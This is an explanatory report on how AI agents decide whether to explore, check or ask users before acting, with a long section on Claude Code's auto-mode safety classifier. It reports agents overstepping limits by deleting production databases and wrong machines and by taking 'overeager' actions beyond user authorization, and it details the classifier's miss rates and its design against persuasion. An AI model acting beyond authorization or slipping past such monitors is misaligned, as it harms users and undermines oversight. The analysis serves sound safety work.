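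*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) gives more direct evidence of too little exploration. In each of 50 rounds, an agent chose which of two other agents should do a job. One of the two was better, and a sensible strategy would have been to try both before settling on one. The choosing agent usually settled within a few rounds, often on the worse one, and never reconsidered.

### A survey before the task is known

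Explore-then-Act, a method from May 2026, lets an agent explore its environment before it receives a task. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) first measured how well agents explore without special training. They put agents in three simulated settings (a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game) and let each agent explore for up to 100 steps. For each setting, they listed facts that a competent explorer should discover, such as the reachable rooms and important objects, and measured the share each agent found. They then gave each agent's notes to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, and measured how its success rate changed.

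| Explorer | Share of facts found | Change in task success (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Training on tasks made both small models explore less, as expected from Liu, Yuan and colleagues' explanation. In the laboratory, Qwen2.5-7B explored for an average of 63 steps before training and seven afterwards. But Claude Opus 4.5 found nearly 90% of the facts with no special training, so poor exploration is not inherent to language models.

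The weaker explorers' notes made the other agent slightly worse at its tasks. A ten-step survey of the household also lowered success, even when the explorer had trained for the job. In the PocketOS case, reading only the page about a recovery period could have similarly misled the agent.

Ye and colleagues then trained models on both skills, with one round of exploration for every five rounds of ordinary tasks. In the exploration rounds, the reward was the share of facts found.

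| Qwen3-4B | Success without a survey | Success with a survey |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Trained on tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Trained on tasks and exploration | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Even without any survey, the agent trained on both skills kept 3.3 points of its 5.6-point gain over training on tasks alone, so learning to explore also changed how it worked. In failed runs, the agent trained on tasks alone repeated the same action 63% of the time and never recovered from an error, while the agent trained on both skills repeated itself 25% of the time and recovered from 20% of its errors.

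The survey itself added 2.3 points to the success rate, before accounting for its cost. If a survey costs $1 and is used for a single task, it pays for itself only if success is worth more than about $43. If the same survey is used for 50 tasks, success on each needs to be worth only about 87 cents. A survey therefore makes more sense when an agent will use the same system repeatedly and the facts don't change between tasks.

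Exploring is also safer in a game than in a company's cloud account. An agent in a game can open boxes and move things around to see what happens, but experimenting like this in a live system could cause the damage that the survey was meant to prevent. A survey of a live system should only read and list, so it may miss properties that only an action would reveal.

### Learning when to stop

If agents misjudge how much to look, developers could try training them directly to judge it better. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, did this with simulated medical consultations. One model questioned a simulated patient, and after each answer a second model decided whether there was enough information for a diagnosis. A third model attempted the diagnosis many times at each of these points, which showed how much each answer had helped.

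The training used pairs of almost identical conversations. In one, the last answer raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50 percentage points, so the right decision was to stop. In the other, a less useful question replaced the last one and the chance stayed below 30%, so the right decision was to continue. Both conversations were the same length, so the model couldn't succeed by counting questions. It also learned from written explanations of why each decision was right.

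The project page for *CaRT* gives a simplified example in which a patient has chest pain and trouble breathing. The immediate diagnosis, a heart attack, is wrong. Asking about stress reveals signs of a panic attack, which is the correct diagnosis. If the questions continue, the patient mentions that their father had a heart attack, and the diagnosis changes back to the wrong one.

The value-of-information formula assumes that an agent can ignore information that doesn't help, but language models don't always do this. The harm from short surveys and the late edits that broke working code suggest the same weakness, so an extra check can do harm even when it uses no time or other resources.

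Without training, the stopping model rarely stopped, no matter how much the patient had said. After ordinary training on examples, it was more likely to stop the longer the conversation ran, regardless of what the answers contained. After training on the paired conversations, it tended to stop just after the decisive answer, and it produced more correct diagnoses than always asking the same number of questions.

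Stopping after a fixed number of questions still worked fairly well. On skin conditions, which were absent from the training, it did better than both the untrained model and the one with ordinary training. CaRT did better than the fixed number, but by a smaller margin than on cases like those in its training.

In a separate test, models classified 102 conversations by whether they contained enough information to stop. The untrained model was right 57% of the time, little better than chance. Training on pairs alone raised this to 85%, while adding explanations gave only 66%. Liu, Qu and colleagues suspect that the 85% is partly due to overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training examples that don't help elsewhere. Their evidence is a further test on only about 30 conversations, so it is unclear how much the explanations helped.

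CaRT also counts every wrong diagnosis the same, whether the model misses a heart attack or a rash. The model therefore learns when an answer is likely to be right, but not how likely it should be before a dangerous decision.

### Too many checks and too little exploration

An agent can check too much and explore too little in the same task. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) showed this with a simulated laboratory. An agent had 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 possible proteins. Each measurement was slightly inaccurate, so the agent had to decide whether to try a new protein or measure a promising one again.

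With data from a real protein, Gemini 2.5 Flash used 92% of its measurements on proteins it had already measured, and DeepSeek V3.1 used 96%. On average, they tried only 3.9 and 2.4 different proteins. Their final choices scored 1.12 and 0.84, compared with 6.09 for a simple scripted strategy that hardly repeated any measurements. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated too few measurements in a search through artificial data, where some repetition was useful. It repeated only 14% of them and often chose a protein it had measured only once.

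The same thing can happen before a deletion. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a script has the wrong path and a 0.5% chance that the folder contains a link to live data, and either mistake would cost $10,000. Printing the path costs two cents and catches nine path errors in ten, which saves $90 on average. Printing it twice more adds four cents and saves nothing. A two-cent search for links that is equally reliable would save $45 on average. An agent that prints the path three times and never looks for links over-checks the path, which wastes four cents, and also under-explores, because it skips the search that would save $45.

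The studies also judge checks by different standards. The file-reading task and the measures of wasted steps assess whether a check helped with the current task. Task2Quiz and the survey experiments test what the agent learned about its surroundings, including facts it might need later. Looking in an unrelated folder can be wasteful by the first standard but useful by the second. Training that rewards only the current task gives an agent no incentive to learn such facts, and it may still leave the agent running familiar tests by routine.

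Telling an agent to check more, or to check less, would therefore address only part of the problem. When Karim and Keon gave the models that repeated too many measurements a tidy summary of their results so far, repetition changed by at most five percentage points. A list of proteins they had not yet tried reduced repetition in all three models, and on the real protein data it helped Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 close most of the gap with the scripted strategy. The equivalent for an agent about to delete something would be a list of possible mistakes about the target that it has not yet ruled out.

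## Asking the user as a kind of check

Inspecting files won't rule out mistakes about what the user wants. If someone asks an agent to "clear out the March reports", the agent can look in the folder to see what the reports contain, but it has to guess or ask whether the user wants them archived or deleted.

In January 2026, Dong and colleagues proposed making that choice by estimating the value of each possible question. Their value-of-information formula needs probabilities and payoffs that a working agent rarely has. Their method gets the probabilities from the language model itself.

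### How the agent values a question

The agent starts with a list of the user's possible intentions and the payoff of each action under each intention. It prompts the language model for the probability of each intention, given the conversation so far. It then finds the action with the highest expected payoff if it acts now.

Next, the model proposes a few questions (five at a time in the guessing games described below), each with a fixed set of answers such as yes and no. For each question, the model predicts how the user would reply under each intention. Weighting those predictions by the probabilities of the intentions gives the chance of each reply. The agent then adds an imagined reply to the conversation and has the model estimate the intentions' probabilities again, which shows the best action after that reply and its expected reward.

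The agent puts these estimates into the formula from the first section, subtracts a fixed penalty per question and asks the question with the highest net value. After each reply, it repeats the calculation. It stops asking and acts when no question has a positive net value, or when it reaches a limit on the number of questions.

### Two intentions with unequal losses

Suppose the agent will either archive or delete the March reports. If the user wants them deleted, archiving them wastes $4 in storage fees and extra work. If the user wants to keep them, deleting them costs whatever it takes to recreate them. The agent estimates a 2% chance that the user wants to keep them. Asking costs $2 of the user's time and always gets a correct answer.

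| Illustrative figures | Reports worth $40 | Reports worth $400 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from deleting | $0.80 | $8.00 |
| Expected loss from archiving | $3.92 | $3.92 |
| Best action without asking | Delete | Archive |
| Value of the question | $0.80 | $3.92 |
| Net value after the $2 cost | −$1.20 | $1.92 |

The agent is 98% sure the user wants the reports deleted in both cases, but it should ask only about the $400 reports. For the $40 reports, asking is worthwhile when the chance that the user wants to keep them is between 5% and 50%. For the $400 reports, the range starts at 0.5%, so higher stakes justify asking at lower uncertainty. An agent that considers only its confidence would treat the two cases the same. If told to act once it is 90% sure, it would delete the reports in both.

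Because the agent can archive the reports, the user's answer can't save more than $4, however valuable the reports are. The option of leaving a database alone limits the value of a question in the same way.

### Fixed numbers of questions and confidence thresholds

Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. In a game of Twenty Questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals for a payoff of 1, and in a medical version, one of 15 diseases for a payoff of 10. In the third task, the agent saw five of a traveller's earlier choices and had to predict which of three flights the traveller would prefer. In the fourth, it had to shop online from requests with details removed.

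The alternatives were to ask nothing, ask a fixed number of questions, let the model decide when to stop, or stop once its stated confidence passed a threshold. The table gives GPT-4.1's payoff after subtracting the penalty for asking questions. For the fixed number and the threshold, it shows the payoff at the best setting in hindsight. The guessing scores match the total from ten animal games and one diagnosis.

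| Task and cost per question | No questions | Best fixed number | Best threshold | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing games, 0.01 | 0.70 | 14.40 | 11.49 | 14.14 |
| Guessing games, 0.05 | 0.70 | 8.30 | 7.84 | 9.07 |
| Flights, 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Flights, 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Shopping, 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Shopping, 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

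A well-chosen fixed number came close to the value-of-information agent and once beat it. But the best number changed with the task and the cost, so a developer would have to find it again each time, while the agent needed no such tuning.

Two games show how the value-of-information agent differs from one that stops at a confidence threshold. In the medical game, an agent with a 90% threshold would have stopped after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. The value-of-information agent kept asking and had reached the correct diagnosis, constipation, by the thirteenth question. In the animal game, it could stop after eight questions with the right answer, an alpaca, at only 55% confidence, whereas the threshold would have required 17 questions.

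Much of the gain came from asking better questions, not just from stopping at the right time. Gemini diagnosed 55% of patients correctly after about eight questions chosen by value, but 30% after a fixed ten.

Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, though this seems to count small deficits as ties. The method failed most clearly when the penalty for asking was high. In a separate series of guessing games with Gemini, it led by 1.36 points when the penalty was 0.05 per question. At a penalty of 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored zero. Gemini must have overestimated what its questions would gain, because an agent with accurate estimates can always choose not to ask, and so should not do worse on average than one that never asks.

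### What a question costs the person who answers it

No users took part in these tests, although the diagnosis task used records of real conversations between doctors and patients. Dong and colleagues chose the penalty for asking a question themselves and applied it equally to every question. They call this a first approximation and leave measuring real effort to later work.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure the effort that an agent's questions demand of the user. It gives each question one point, plus up to two more if the question is hard to read or not worth asking. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations between agents and simulated users. When both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators judged the one with the higher score more tiring in 75% of cases, excluding ties. The number of words in the questions predicted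 their judgements little better than chance. People apparently mind a pointless question more than a long one, and counting every question equally ignores this.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a gate adapted from the value-of-information method on eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, in customer-service tasks. The gate did not reduce the burden on users, but strict limits on the number of questions did. A limit of one question cut the burden by 73% but kept only 49% of the improvement from asking. A limit of three cut it by 36% and kept 80%. This is only a partial test of Dong and colleagues' idea, because the gate estimated how much a question would reveal about the user's needs, not how serious a mistake would be.

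A strict limit on questions is dangerous when an agent is about to delete something, because it may already have used its only question on something trivial. Zhang and colleagues exempt confirmations that a company's policy requires, and any limit on a working agent would need a similar exception.

### Training a model to respond to a stated cost

Calculating the value of every possible question takes many calls to the model. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, instead train a model to adjust its behaviour to costs stated in its prompt. The model can answer directly, ask a question, or answer several interpretations at once. Its reward is

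R = accuracy − α·(number of questions) − β·(words in the answer),

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100, α is the cost of a question and β the cost of a word.

During training, one copy of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, plays the user and another plays the assistant. For each query and pair of penalties, the researchers work out which sequence of choices has the highest average reward across all the query's meanings, then train the assistant on the best conversations that follow that sequence. Averaging over the meanings keeps the assistant from learning to guess just because a guess happened to be right.

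The table shows how often each model asked a question on AmbigQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, many of them ambiguous.

| Cost of a question (α) | 0 | 2 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 55% | 43% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 34% | 30% | 22% |

Without special training, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the user more often as the cost of asking rose. The trained model correctly asked less often, including at costs it had not seen in training, but it was less reliable on individual queries. Where raising the cost from 0 to 20 should have changed whether it asked, it made the right change in 45% of cases on AmbigQA and 62% on a set of financial questions.

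Describing the user to the agent may work better than giving it a number. *LHAW* (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help, was working on something else, or should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. The model asked fewer questions as the user's time became more valuable.

Berant and colleagues also used simulated users, and their reward is the same for all wrong answers, whatever harm they might cause. The model therefore learned to respond to the burden of asking but not to how much harm a wrong answer could do. Dong and colleagues' method accounts for both, but it relies on the model's estimates every time.

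### Informative questions and useful ones

A question can be informative without helping the agent act. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a cooperative version of Battleship. A captain searches for hidden ships on an eight-by-eight board and can either shoot or ask a yes-or-no question. A partner who sees the whole board answers, sometimes incorrectly.

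The researchers had models propose up to ten questions and chose the one with the highest expected information gain,

EIG = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)·p) − H(ε).

Here p is the chance that the true answer is yes, ε is the chance that the partner answers wrongly, and H(x) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability x. The gain is greatest when yes and no are equally likely. If one answer in ten is wrong, the best question yields only 0.53 bits.

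Better questions alone raised the targeting scores of GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their scores rose much more when a program also calculated the best shot and decided when to ask. It asked only if the chance of a hit after the answer, reduced by 5% to reflect the delay, was higher than the chance of a hit now. With all these aids, Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76, above GPT-5's 0.72. The weaker models had been collecting information that they couldn't use to choose good shots.

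In this study, 42 people played 126 games with each other as a human baseline, but GPT-5 answered the questions that the models asked. People and GPT-5 asked about eight questions per game, while the weaker models used nearly all of their 15.

Information gain also ignores the stakes. In the example of the March reports, the question resolves 0.14 bits of uncertainty regardless of whether the reports are worth $40 or $400. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that aimed to reduce uncertainty with one that estimated the value of each question. On ambiguous questions, with GPT-5.4 mini, the agents that aimed to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

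Their method also accounts for a user who corrects the agent after it acts. If the user can easily reject a draft answer, the draft serves the same purpose as a question, so the agent asks less. Like OpenAI's advice to adjust later, this reasoning fails for a permanent deletion.

### When the model's probabilities are wrong

The method depends on accurate probability estimates. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the user wants the $400 reports, but the model estimates 0.4%. The agent then values the question at $1.60, less than the $2 it costs to ask, so it deletes the reports and takes on an expected loss of $8. Dong and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where the stakes were higher. A developer could correct the estimates first, as Ding and colleagues did before putting them in the prompt.

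Correcting an agent's probabilities doesn't help if it never considers the right possibility. In the guessing games, the agent had a complete list of animals or diseases, but an agent at work has to write its own list, and it has no reason to ask about a possibility it left out. Agents often fail to notice such gaps. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), agents passed 75–89% of tasks when they had all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to recognize that something was missing and decide whether to ask.

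### What only inspection can settle

The user may not know the answer either. Dong and colleagues' method predicts each reply by assuming that a possibility is true and working out what the user would say. This is reasonable for the user's own wishes, but not for facts about the system. If the possibility is that a storage volume also serves production, the model may predict that the user will say so, when the real user doesn't know. The method then gives a high value to a question that can't reveal the problem. Even informed people make mistakes. Grand and colleagues' human players answered 7.5% of questions incorrectly, although they could see the whole board. People also often approve prompts without reading them.

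| Uncertainty | How to settle it |
|---|---|
| Whether to archive the reports or delete them | Ask the user |
| Whether the user authorized this deletion | Reread the request, then ask if it is unclear |
| Which services use a volume | Look it up |
| Where a path or a Windows junction leads | Inspect it |
| Whether anyone still needs an old database | Look up its recent use, then ask its owner |

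An agent that confuses uncertainty about the request with uncertainty about its environment can underestimate its risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent has misunderstood the request and a separate 1% chance that its path points to the wrong folder, and either mistake would cost $10,000. Asking the user catches nine in ten misunderstandings but no path errors. If the agent assumes that asking catches nine in ten errors of both kinds, it will estimate the remaining expected loss at about $20, when it is actually about $110. Inspecting the path for two cents would remove $90 of that loss if the inspection catches nine in ten path errors.

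Agents may be able to resolve most of their uncertainty without asking the user. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified 19,022 uncertain steps in simulated retail and airline customer service. In 10.9% of them, only the user could resolve the uncertainty. In the other 89.1%, the agent could resolve it from records, company policy, calculation or the earlier conversation. These included 645 steps where the agent needlessly asked the user. The percentages don't account for how much harm a mistake at each step would do, and an agent with a vaguer assignment might need to ask more often.

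Li and colleagues built a system that decides whether an agent should ask the user or inspect its environment. It generates five guesses at the user's goal and estimates the probabilities of the agent's next actions under each one. If different guesses lead to different actions, the agent asks the user. If the guesses lead to the same likely actions but the right one is still unclear under each guess, the agent inspects the environment. With a small model, Qwen3-8B, this raised task success from 17.4% to 28.2%. Asking alone reached 25.2%, and inspection alone 22.9%.

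The system can still miss the confident mistakes that Song and Cai describe, because all five guesses may lead to the same delete command.

### Whether to look or ask first

Li and colleagues resolve unclear goals first, because the goal determines which facts matter. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found a further reason to do so in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, where they removed information from agents' instructions and supplied it at different points during the work. In one set of tool-using tasks, agents told the missing goal after 10% of the work had a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. The chance was 50% when they were told after 30% of the work and 39% after 70%, about the same as when they were never told. Supplying missing inputs, such as which data source to use, still helped until about halfway, perhaps because agents could find some of them by exploring.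 The samples were small, but the difference between goals and inputs is plausible, since a wrong goal can spoil every later step.

It is usually better for an agent to check its environment before asking the user about a particular deletion. Checking can provide the details that would have helped Crane spot the mistake, or show that a question is necessary, as it did when Sol couldn't find the three virtual machines.

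## Claude Code's permission prompts and the classifier that replaced them

Even after an agent has checked its environment, it has to decide which actions to ask the user about. Claude Code originally avoided this decision by asking, by default, for approval of every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Users who found this intolerable could turn off all the prompts.

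Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) had already introduced a sandbox that limited what commands could reach. But a sandbox must be configured for each new capability, and many tasks need network access that breaks the isolation. In March 2026 Anthropic added auto mode, in which a second model, called the classifier, decides whether an action may go ahead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

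### What users did with the prompts

Anthropic reported in August that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so a careful user would approve most of them too, and the approval rate alone doesn't show that users weren't reading the prompts. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting a task. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that people think about plans but approve commands with little thought. Part of the gap may exist because a plan contains many choices that a user can dislike even if none of them is dangerous.

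Reviewing a plan is still a good use of a person's attention, because a plan comes once per task and explains what the commands are for. But a plan can't expose a mistake about the environment, so Crane might well have approved one to delete "the staging volume".

Claude Code asked for approval so often that many users reduced the number of prompts themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of people using it on the command line had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. These rules often covered a whole programming language, which in practice allows the agent to do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

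Few of the prompts probably concerned irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to assess a sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through the company's public API. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that asked permission for every call would ask about 124 reversible actions for each irreversible one.

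The 0.8% figure is rough because Claude judged each call from its context alone, and some calls may have come from tests or simulations. It also covers all actions that can't be undone, whether or not they were mistakes. The same study found a person involved in some way in 73% of calls, which Anthropic considers an upper limit because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.

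Experienced users let Claude Code run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Watching and interrupting can work well while an agent edits code for half an hour, but it would not have saved PocketOS's database, which an agent deleted in nine seconds.

Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to seek approval before acting in 11%. Most of its stops had little to do with preventing accidents.

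Auto mode may reduce these questions too. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to clarify. The classifier can replace a user's approval of a command, but not the user's answer about whether to archive or delete the March reports.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Before changing the default, Anthropic compared the classifier with people approving commands by hand. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

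Of the 1,053 planted commands, the testers stopped 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught only six that the classifier would have allowed, so having them also review everything it cleared would have raised detection from 89% to 89.6%.

Testers became less likely to notice danger as they saw more prompts, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. So when an agent checks by asking a person, earlier questions can lower s in the formula for when to check.

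This can change whether a question is worth asking. The first section's example assumed a one-in-10,000 chance of deleting the wrong $200,000 database and a $2 question that would catch nine in ten such mistakes.

| Share of mistakes the person stops | Harm prevented by asking about the database | Loss above which a $2 question is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, as assumed earlier | $18.00 | $22,000 |
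| 17%, early in a session | $3.40 | $118,000 |
| 5%, after 50 prompts | $1.00 | $400,000 |

Someone who clicks without reading spends much less than $2, so the last question may still be worth asking on its own. The larger problem is that the earlier prompts made it less valuable. If 50 prompts about scratch files reduce detection from 17% to 5%, they lower the value of the next question about the database by $2.40, or about five cents per prompt. Even before counting anyone's time, that is more than twice the cost of the two-cent look in the same example.

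Fatigue explains only part of the poor result. Even early in a session, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so showing fewer prompts would not be enough to make people good reviewers. A bare command may not show what it will destroy, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. People who click quickly also reach 50 prompts sooner, so some of the decline could reflect who was answering the later prompts rather than fatigue.

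Anthropic was evaluating its own product in a test environment, with commands chosen to be clearly dangerous. An engineer responsible for a live database would probably read more carefully than a paid tester. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for this comparison, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The results are good evidence that routine prompts are a weak safeguard, but they don't show how well people perform when they have chosen to supervise something important.

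### Three tiers of review

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of action:

- Tools that only read, such as those for opening files and searching text, run without review.
- File edits inside the project folder also run without review, because users can inspect and reverse them with version control.
- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and file changes outside the project.

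This is staged checking. The first stage takes little compute and sorts actions by type, so an agent can read the project's files any number of times without interrupting anyone.

Edits inside the project are exempt because a mistake there should do little damage, not because mistakes are unlikely. But if the agent overwrites a file that git does not track, git cannot restore it, and the user may have no copy. Anthropic has since removed the exemption for certain protected files, so changes to them now go to the classifier.

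Users can still approve particular commands in advance. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run the project's tests. Lemos lost a production database to tests that Sol ran, and even a narrow rule approving test commands could allow a similar accident, because those commands would run without the classifier checking them. Anthropic offers a setting that suspends all these rules for shell commands, which sends nearly every command to the classifier but adds a short wait each time.

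### A fast filter followed by slower reasoning

The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. First, a fast filter gives a one-word verdict on the action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the filter flags the action, the model reviews the same information again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower, more expensive reasoning runs only when there is some sign of danger.

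Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

If nearly all of the 10,000 calls were harmless, the filter alone would have wrongly stopped about 850 of them. The slower reasoning stage cleared about 95% of these false alarms, leaving about 40. But it also cleared about one in nine of the overeager actions that the filter had caught, so the number missed rose from three or four out of 52 to about nine.

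Whether this is a good exchange depends on L, the loss from a missed action, and a, the cost of a false alarm. Per 10,000 calls, the reasoning stage avoids 810 false alarms. If d of those calls are dangerous, it lets through an extra 0.104·d of them on average. Ignoring the cost of the reasoning itself, adding it is a bad trade when

0.104·d·L > 810·a.

The table gives the loss above which the filter alone would be better.

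| Dangerous calls per 10,000 | False alarm costs $0.10 | False alarm costs $2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $7,800 | $156,000 |
| 1 | $780 | $15,600 |
| 10 | $78 | $1,560 |

Ten cents is a plausible cost for a block when the agent can recover by itself. A block doesn't end the session, because Claude receives the reason and usually finds another way to continue. At that cost, if one call in 10,000 is dangerous, the reasoning stage is a good trade for a folder worth $100 but a bad one for a production database worth $200,000, so using one setting for both is a compromise.

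The filter alone would also bring back the prompts that auto mode was meant to remove. Claude Code prompts the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. An agent doing only harmless work would reach 20 blocks after about 235 calls at a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, and after about 5,000 calls at 0.4%. A stricter classifier could therefore interrupt people so often that they become less attentive.

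The 17% miss rate is uncertain, since nine misses in 52 are compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. The sample may also be unrepresentative. Anthropic took it from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so it leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

Even with a low false-alarm rate, a classifier can deny harmless calls in many sessions. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless calls would have a 10% chance of at least one denial.

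### "Cancel my job"

An agent can check its environment and still not know what the user wants. In one case from Anthropic's internal records, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent queried the cluster, a group of computers that many people share, and tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The list of jobs did not show which one the user meant. Sol made a similar mistake when it couldn't find three virtual machines and removed three others.

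Auto mode blocks this deletion because the user had not named the job and somebody else might own it. Suppose the closest match is right 80% of the time and cancelling the wrong job wastes $500 of computing. Deleting the match without asking then has an expected loss of $100, so it is worth spending $2 to ask the user. If the list shows only one job, under the user's own account, the chance of error might be one in 1,000. The expected loss would then be 50 cents, which is less than the $2 cost of asking.

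The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls, so it can't tell whether the agent found a job's name in a list or invented it. Anthropic withholds the results mainly for security and accepts this limitation.

Anthropic also withholds Claude's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier that a risky action is safe. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and the results, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest of these, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

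A later rule solves part of the problem by letting Claude delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the same session, since the classifier has the commands that created them. The user generally has to name anything else before Claude may delete it.

Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were also about the user's wishes, not the environment. The classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) has not authorized a force-push, which can overwrite the history of shared code. Under Anthropic's current documentation, users must name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. This should prevent some misses, but it will also block actions that users wanted but requested loosely.

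Ambiguous requests remain difficult for auto mode. An independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested it on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found many more misses than Anthropic had reported, partly because harmful edits inside the project never reached the classifier.

### Showing the classifier what is at stake

Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about the environment. This changed, for example, how it handles `git reset --hard`, which returns a project to its last saved version and discards any later changes. From June 2026, auto mode blocked this command unless the user had explicitly requested it, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.182 to v2.1.183 Major Updates* (2026). The rule applied even when there were no unsaved changes to lose.

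By August, Claude Code was running `git status` before such commands. The check takes a moment and shows the classifier whether there is uncommitted work the command could discard.

Suppose one reset in ten would destroy $50 worth of work, and each block costs $2 because the user has to confirm the command. Over ten resets, allowing them all would lose $50, and blocking them all would cost $20. Running `git status` first and blocking only the dangerous reset would cost $2, because the check reduces both misses and false alarms.

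But `git status` does not show who made the changes. If Claude has just written a failed fix, discarding it may be what the user wants. OpenAI's agents had the same difficulty when they had to undo their own edits without touching the user's. By default, `git status` also leaves out files that git is set to ignore, which can include local settings and databases. A command that deletes the whole folder would delete those too.

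Anthropic made a similar addition for `git push`, which uploads code to another copy of the project. Pushing company code to the team's private repository is routine, but pushing it to a public one exposes the code. The classifier now takes account of whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

It is less clear how reliably the classifier can tell whether a repository is public. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier treats a repository as private unless its host and name suggest otherwise or the conversation contains evidence that the repository is public. If Claude runs a command that reports the repository's visibility, Claude Code does not include the output in the requests it sends to the classifier. The agent may therefore have evidence that a repository is public while the classifier still treats it as private.

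Another rule addresses the mistake behind several of Sol's deletions. Auto mode blocks a command that would forcibly delete a whole folder if the folder's path is stored in a variable whose value does not appear in the conversation. Claude can then rerun the command with the full path written out, which takes one extra step but makes the target visible to the classifier. The rule could still fail if the conversation shows a value that did not take effect in the session where the delete command runs.

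### Running the command before approving it

Even the full text of a command may not reveal what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which normally removes files that a program can rebuild. The instructions are in a separate file, the Makefile. Depending on the project, `make clean` might delete only the build folder or also the source code and its history, and a classifier that receives only the command can't tell which.

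Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. Caper records which files changed and gives a short report to a model that decides whether to approve the command. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result, so the command runs only once. If not, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why the model rejected the command.

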